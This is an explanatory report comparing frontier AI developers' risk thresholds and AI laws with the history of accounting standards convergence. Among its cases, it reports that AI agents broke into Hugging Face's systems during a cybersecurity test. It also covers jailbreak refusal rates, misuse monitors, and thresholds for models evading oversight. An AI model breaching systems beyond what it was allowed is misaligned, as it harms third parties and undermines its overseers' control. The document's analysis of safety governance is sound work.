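# Harmonizing AI risk thresholds: what the convergence of accounting standards shows

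## What AI risk thresholds and accounting standards are

In AI safety, a threshold is a stated level at which a model's developer or a government calls for stronger safeguards. The level may concern what the model can do, how much harm it is likely to cause, or how much computation was used to train it. Accounting standards are the rules by which companies calculate and present their profits, assets and debts. In both fields, several bodies write rules for the same thing, so differences in the results may reflect the rules more than the companies or models being assessed. Accountants have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and AI developers and governments took it up in 2024.

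### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies state most of their AI thresholds in safety frameworks. These are policies in which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one by November 2025. The frameworks vary in scope and detail, but most describe evaluations meant to bring out everything a model can do, the capability levels that trigger extra protection, security against theft of the model, and responses ranging from restricting access to pausing development. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that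 act on their own.

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish risk thresholds under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it mitigated them adequately. Each also agreed to explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples, take advice from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and monitor how close its models came to the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk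 below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it at all. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their thresholds.

The commitments let a company base its thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or something else. The only formal requirement was that it be possible to assess whether a model had breached them. All sixteen companies could therefore keep the commitments while setting thresholds that nobody could compare. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the same press release that thresholds "need to be interoperable", but the commitments contain no procedure for making them so.

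A day later, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to follow before the French summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. They named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: helping people without state backing to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. China took part in the summit but did not sign. The agreement was a promise of harmonization, which means making thresholds comparable through a common minimum, a shared measurement procedure, or both.

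### One threshold from definition to safeguard

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first applied its highest cybersecurity threshold in 2026. The case shows how much happens between defining a threshold and making a decision based on it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and safeguards must be in place during its development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws unknown to the software's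 maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs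 JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and chained several operating system flaws together to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

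On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. This was a judgement, because the definition gives no number for "many" systems and the expert-led tests that OpenAI described concern a browser and an operating system. The higher rating was the cautious choice and may well be right, but another company could have given the lower rating, High, based on the same results.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, after AI agents (not Astra) broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. For the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. On a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused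 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that stop unauthorized actions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It released the model on 3 September after deciding that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard for which the framework also gives no figure.

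### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

OpenAI's Critical level is a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers often express such levels as uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Capability thresholds are the most common type in safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The brief presents them as a compromise because they are more closely tied to actual harm than the amount of computation is, and developers can test for them more easily than they can estimate risk. Their weakness is that the same ability can do more or less damage depending on who has access to the model and what they use it for.

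A risk threshold is a stated level of likelihood and severity of harm that someone judges unacceptable. For example, a company might declare that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This type of threshold has the most direct link to what people care about. Aviation regulators set such limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of flights and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has little history from which to estimate probabilities, and some failures may be of a kind nobody has seen. Choosing the number is also a moral and political decision, which better statistics would not settle.

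A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. Outsiders can verify it, and no one has to test the model first. But it is a rough proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous small models and catch harmless large ones. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that nobody should use them alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum would use them at most as a first filter.

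In principle, the types of threshold work together. A compute threshold identifies the models worth testing, an acceptable level of risk determines where the capability threshold should lie, and the developer acts on the capability threshold because it can measure capability. But frameworks often don't state the acceptable level of risk. Bengio and colleagues found that many do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact, so a reader has to infer the acceptable risk from the company's responses. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, specifies a severity but no probability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the updated frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. When companies don't state the risk they accept, their frameworks are harder to compare, because two companies may use the same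 words for a capability but have quite different amounts of risk in mind.

### Two sets of rules, two profits

Financial statements are a company's formal record of its finances. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over a period. The balance sheet shows what the company owns, what it owes and the difference, called equity, on a given date. Investors and lenders use these figures to choose between companies, so they need to know that a profit of 10 million means roughly the same thing in different companies' accounts.

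A company's profit depends on accounting rules, which determine when it records a cost, so profit can differ from cash flow. Accountants call a country's rules its generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes US GAAP under authority delegated by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes.

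An invented company has yearly revenue of $100 million and running costs of $70 million. In its first year it also spends $20 million on developing a product that will sell for four years. One set of rules requires the company to expense the $20 million, which means subtracting it all from profit at once. Another requires the company to capitalize it, which means recording an asset and subtracting $5 million from profit in each of the four years. Ignoring tax, the accounts are as follows, in millions of dollars.

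| Year | Profit if expensed | Profit if capitalized | Gap in equity at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | |

The cash and the total are the same in both columns. But an investor who saw only the first year would think one company was two and a half times as profitable as the other, and an investor who saw only the second year would think the other company was more profitable. US GAAP and IFRS differ in a similar way. US GAAP requires companies to expense most development costs, while IFRS requires them to capitalize those costs once a project passes certain tests, including that the company can finish the product and expects to earn money from it. Expensing is meant to keep doubtful assets off the balance sheet, and capitalizing is meant to match a cost to the years that benefit from it.

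The counterpart in AI would be a model that is above a risk threshold under one safety framework and below it under another. This parallel is an inference, and it is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the invented company's two profit figures come from the same invoices, so anyone who knows both rules can convert one figure into the other. Two safety frameworks may require different tests, and a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other. Second, a separate board writes the rules that a listed company applies, and an outside auditor checks the result, whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold for Astra, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

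### Four degrees of comparability

Accountants have dealt with such gaps in four ways, which call for progressively more agreement between the rule-makers.

Reconciliation leaves every rule unchanged. The company keeps its accounts under one set of rules and adds a reconciliation statement, a table that converts profit and equity into the figures another set would give, one difference at a time. For the invented company's first year, the table would start with a profit of 10, add back the 20 of development spending, subtract 5 for the first year's share of that spending and arrive at 25. A loose equivalent in AI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain in words how its practices align with a Californian law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This comparison is again an inference.

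An equivalence decision is a regulator's ruling that compliance with another jurisdiction's rules counts as compliance with its own. The company no longer has to prepare a second set of figures. But the reader sees either the 10 or the 25 with no reconciliation table, and so may know less than they would with one, even though the two systems are now more closely linked in law.

In convergence, two standard-setters change their rules to reduce the differences between them. For example, they might agree on common tests for when development spending becomes an asset. Adoption goes furthest, because a jurisdiction replaces its own standards with another whole set. It may still leave out a part it dislikes, which accountants call a carve-out, and companies may still interpret the same sentence differently.

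More agreement on standards does not always make accounts more comparable. Accounts are comparable when like things look alike and unlike things look different, whereas uniformity only requires everyone to use the same form. If every company had to expense all development costs, a firm with a finished and promising product would report the same figures as a firm that had spent the same money on a failure. These uniform accounts would hide the difference an investor most wants to see. Judging from the weaknesses described above, a single compute threshold for all developers carries a similar risk, because it can put a harmless large model in the same class as a dangerous one. In a history of reporting standards for Board Agenda, Robert Eccles and Kazbi Soonawalla recall that critics of accounting convergence feared this kind of shift from flexible "harmonisation" to rigid "standardisation".

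In 1973 accountancy bodies from countries including France, Japan, Mexico and the United States founded the International Accounting Standards Committee, the forerunner of the IASB. In 2002 the IASB and the FASB agreed to converge their rules under the Norwalk Agreement, and the European Union decided that companies listed on its stock exchanges must use IFRS from 2005. In 2007 the SEC dropped the reconciliation requirement for foreign companies that file under IFRS. In 2012 the SEC's staff issued a final report that did not recommend American adoption of IFRS, which had seemed the natural next step, and from 2013 the two boards wound down their joint work.

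The share of firms outside North America that use IFRS nevertheless rose from 53.3% in 2011 to 76.7% in 2022, according to research by David Koo, John Jiang and Isabel Wang reported in George Mason University's *Does the world need a 'universal language' of accounting?* Comparisons by the accounting firms KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers suggest that the differences between IFRS and US GAAP had peaked before 2012. Koo's explanation is that the boards still consult each other when they write new standards, which the article calls "managed divergence". He thinks this arrangement may serve investors better than a single standard, since the two sets are of roughly equal quality and switching might cost more than it is worth.

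## How developers word their thresholds

Accountants comparing two sets of rules start by listing the differences. AI thresholds have to be compared part by part, because two companies may agree about a danger but disagree about who could cause it. The most important parts are the actor the model helps, the baseline (what that actor could do without the model), the severity of the harm, whether the trigger is a capability or an outcome, the test, and the consequence for the developer.

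Developers derive the wording of their thresholds from threat models, which describe how an AI model could lead to serious harm. Developers typically begin cybersecurity threat models with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and may look to past disasters like the NotPetya attack, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). They also make assumptions about the attackers, who range from novices to advanced hacking groups, and about the tools, skills and resources an attack needs. Developers that make different assumptions will write different thresholds even if they fear the same attack.

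In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the threshold wording of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the paper took Anthropic's position on cyberattack from the earliest, version 3.0. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists later changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyberattack.

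### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower level for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. Google DeepMind has a single level. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's current wording is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The lower levels compare as follows.

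| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Severity | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" |
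| Trigger | Capability | Capability | Outcome |
| Test | None named | None named | None named |
| Consequence | Filters on answers, vetted access, security against theft | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Security and deployment safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the actor by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. A poor graduate student in biology or a rich group without a biologist could therefore fall within one developer's threshold but outside another's. Developers also label skill differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, while Microsoft gives a science education as its example of a "medium-skilled" actor.

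The baseline can matter even more. In an invented example, 2 in 100 novices could make a known agent with the tools of 2021, 5 in 100 with the AI models of 2023, and 8 in 100 with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with 2021 but raises it by 60% compared with 2023. A company using the later baseline could call the uplift modest without disputing the test results.

None of the three thresholds names a test. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI leaves out the details of its capability evaluations, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Developers choose tests for each model. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, measuring how well it automated work on acquiring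 a pathogen, and using LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Developers have a good reason to keep this freedom, since a test stops being informative once every new model passes it. But an outsider can't tell from the threshold alone what result would cross it.

Anthropic defines its higher level in more detail. It applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The baseline is the best AI models of 2023, and the harm is comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In the previous generation of the policy, the actor at this level was a state weapons programme with moderate resources. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat. A model can also reach that level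 if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat using connected equipment and no human. Anthropic's wording has no direct counterpart to this second criterion, because the model isn't helping any actor.

The companies have applied the lower level several times. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent as High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places the model above Anthropic's lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, below the higher one.

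### Cyberattack

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It can do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI doesn't specify which attackers it means or what baseline to compare against. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

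Anterola and colleagues judge that these two thresholds describe roughly the same harm. But a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. For example, a model that can automate an entire intrusion meets OpenAI's threshold even if only a few trusted people can use it, though it may then add little expected harm.

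OpenAI's Critical level, which Astra reached in September 2026, has no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic described the worrying abilities, including finding new chains of zero-day exploits, but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards "are not clear at present". It removed the category in version 3.0 without specifying either.

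That gap exists only in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a Californian law that took effect in January 2026. The framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into capability tiers, so a comparison limited to the voluntary policy would be incomplete.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, starting from a fixed point of entry. In April 2026, two companies had models that could do something in this test that no earlier model had managed, and their policies treated the result very differently. Anterola and colleagues collected the results below, each obtained with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

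| Model | Released | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The institute reported in April that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the figure of 6 comes from a later evaluation. Ten runs can show that a model is able to finish the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. The same calculation for 6 in 10 gives about 26% to 88%. The ranges overlap, so these runs alone don't establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. Results also depend on the token budget.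 Models got up to 59% further when testers raised it from 10 million to 100 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into systems to find hidden data, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High, as it had its earlier systems (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). This rating meant OpenAI needed safeguards in place before releasing the model.

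Anthropic had no corresponding threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect on 2 April, would have imposed the same requirements whether Mythos Preview had completed none of the attacks or all ten. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* nevertheless includes tests of cybersecurity skills alongside those related to the policy. *Section 3*, a published summary of the card's cyber chapter, reports that the model reached the top of nearly all existing cybersecurity benchmarks. With little human steering, it could find zero-day flaws in open-source and closed-source software and write working exploits for them.

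Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the general public. It gave access only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and used automated classifiers to monitor for misuse. It restricted access because the capabilities are dual-use, so criminals could use them to find and exploit the same flaws that partners could repair.

Anthropic later made this a standing arrangement. In September it released one model in two versions, according to the system card. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks many risky cyber requests, although it will look for flaws in source code. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Because the model had become more capable, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. *Introducing Claude Fable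 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same division for the November models, with a verification programme for organizations that want the less restricted version.

Anthropic applied strict safeguards to Mythos Preview without a cyber threshold requiring them, but it did so at its own discretion. Outsiders could not have predicted the safeguards from the policy, and if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, nobody could have pointed to a cyber threshold that it had ignored. The nearest parallel in accounting, which is an inference, is a cost that one company must disclose and another discloses by choice. Investors can use both figures, but they can count on only the required disclosure being repeated the next year.

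### Automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development. Here the actor is the developer itself, and the danger is indirect, because faster progress would bring the other dangerous capabilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

Anthropic gives two ways to meet its threshold. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling.

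"Double the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81 times, so the threshold is an 81-fold gain in a single year. Simply doubling the ninefold gain would wrongly give 18. Some readers misread an earlier version in a different way, taking a phrase about compressing two years of progress into one to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic corrected this in version 3.1. The two readings set different thresholds because twice as much research effort need not produce twice as much progress.

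A model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level applies if a research agent outperforms humans, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's wording covers both a marked acceleration of AI progress and the full automation of a research team's work. The wording is more similar here than for cybersecurity, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all refer to the speed of progress. But the speedup is fivefold in OpenAI's Critical level and twofold in Anthropic's threshold.

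Anthropic's choice of the words "observe or expect" had consequences. In an SEC filing on 10 November 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, the company stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. If the wording had covered only observed results from existing models, Anthropic might well not have made the declaration.

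METR, an outside evaluator, had come close to the same conclusion about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its summary of pre-release tests, METR (2026) was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. So the case that a model has crossed the threshold depends much more on the speed of progress than on whether the model can replace the staff.

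Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI. The doubling in Anthropic's policy is relative to progress made without significant AI help, not to the previous year's rate. It also refers to AI capabilities in aggregate, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

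Outsiders can't easily convert one figure into the other. The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts.

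### What happens after a model crosses a threshold

The same rating can have different consequences within one framework. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for biology or cybersecurity requires security controls and, before an outside release, safeguards against misuse. A High rating for AI self-improvement requires only the security controls.

Anthropic has changed what it commits to do when a threshold is crossed more than it has changed the thresholds themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy included a promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause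 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a change from a "binary trigger" to more flexible responses.

Version 3.4 has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For automated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, complete logs of its AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding and include a strong argument that even the best-equipped attackers, or malicious insiders with full access, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

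It argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written from inside the company, adds that Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy, so the old promise was less binding than many people believed. Both points are fair, but a promise that a company can revise in public still has some force, because revising it attracts criticism. A plan that leaves more room for judgement gives critics less to hold the company to.

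Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause. At the start of December, it was delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

The other two companies also take their rivals into account. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", which depends partly on what other developers have released, and that Google DeepMind expects its framework to protect society effectively only if others provide similar protection. A company's response to a crossed threshold may therefore depend on its competitors' thresholds, so the differences in wording matter to the companies as well as to outside readers.

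### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR also reproduces the wording of several other developers as of December 2025. Meta starts from harmful outcomes and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that leads to one of them. The word "uniquely" makes this test hard to meet, since a model that adds nothing to what rival models already offer might not qualify. For biological and chemical weapons, the scenarios range from small groups with little skill making known weapons of medium impact to experts with extensive resources developing new ones. Meta will stop developing a model that reaches its critical level if it can't reduce the risk. Its framework covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but not automated AI research.

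Microsoft uses four levels, from low to critical, and describes the actor at each one. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the low level serves as a baseline and covers models that reveal only what is already public. A model is medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. It is high if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a new threat or to a medium-skilled person with a known one. It is critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it would greatly lower the barriers that a person with little skill faces in making and using a known one. "High" is the second-highest level at both Microsoft and OpenAI, but OpenAI places a beginner's access to known weapons at that level, while Microsoft places it at critical.

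Amazon sets critical capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research, and promises safeguards when a model crosses one. xAI, the developer of Grok, relies on quantitative benchmarks much more than most companies do, and groups its risks under malicious use and loss of control. Its thresholds are easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", but they are only as good as the benchmarks. Mythos Preview's near-perfect scores in cybersecurity show how quickly a benchmark can lose its value.

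METR's catalogue of twelve companies includes no Chinese developer, although Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments. A common standard based on those twelve policies would start without any wording from Chinese developers.

### Counting what the policies share

METR's catalogue also counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
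| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

The counts show that developers largely agree on what a framework should contain, although three of the policies have no capability thresholds and five have no commitment to test models at full strength. But the counts don't measure how strict an element is. Microsoft's four levels, Google DeepMind's expected harm and xAI's benchmarks each add one to the same total. METR cautions that some of the policies differ substantially. Cohere's, for example, deals with malware and discriminatory outputs more than with catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues place METR's catalogue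 and a 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues among studies of the frameworks' structure. They present their own work as the next step, translating the wording into comparable terms.

A company can also be counted as covering a threat it has only discussed. METR lists cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which discussed them but set no threshold. The totals also go out of date quickly. METR counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but less than three months later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

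## How laws and governments draw the line

A safety framework covers whatever the company that writes it chooses, but legislators have to define which developers have duties, which of their models count, what harm the rules are meant to prevent and which incidents a developer must report. Two laws can share one of these definitions and differ on the others. California and New York define a catastrophe in the same words, for example, but California gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives 72 hours.

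### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard is relative and hard to apply, Article 51 adds a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

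The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The rules have no revenue test, so a start-up with one very large model has the same core duties as Google.

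The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as significant effects on the European market that come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if those effects can spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. A model that manipulated voters across Europe could meet it without injuring anyone.

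Companies can show they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers" and explains how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to model capabilities, must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company may also include risk estimates or the model's propensities (how it tends to behave) in the tiers.

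The Code therefore standardizes the form of a threshold and lets each company choose the level. One developer could set its top cyber tier at completing a simulated network attack in half of all attempts, and another could set it at finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser. Both tiers are measurable, but nobody can convert one into the other.

The Code is more exact about incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as a cybersecurity breach.

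### California and New York

California enacted SB 53, the first of the two state laws, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later training. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

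The European and Californian thresholds use the same unit but may not count the same computation. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could follow both sets of rules correctly and get different totals for the same model.

California puts numbers on the harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

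- given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The details narrow this definition considerably. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property, the second condition isn't met, because a human was supervising. The Code of Practice has no such restriction on cyber offence. Ten separate attacks that each cause $300 million in damage don't together count as a catastrophe either. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which serves as a baseline much like Google DeepMind's. The definition doesn't specify a probability.

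SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their own capability thresholds, and to comply with it. This makes each company's thresholds legally enforceable, but the law sets no capability threshold of its own, so they aren't comparable across companies. A developer can still change its thresholds, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents.

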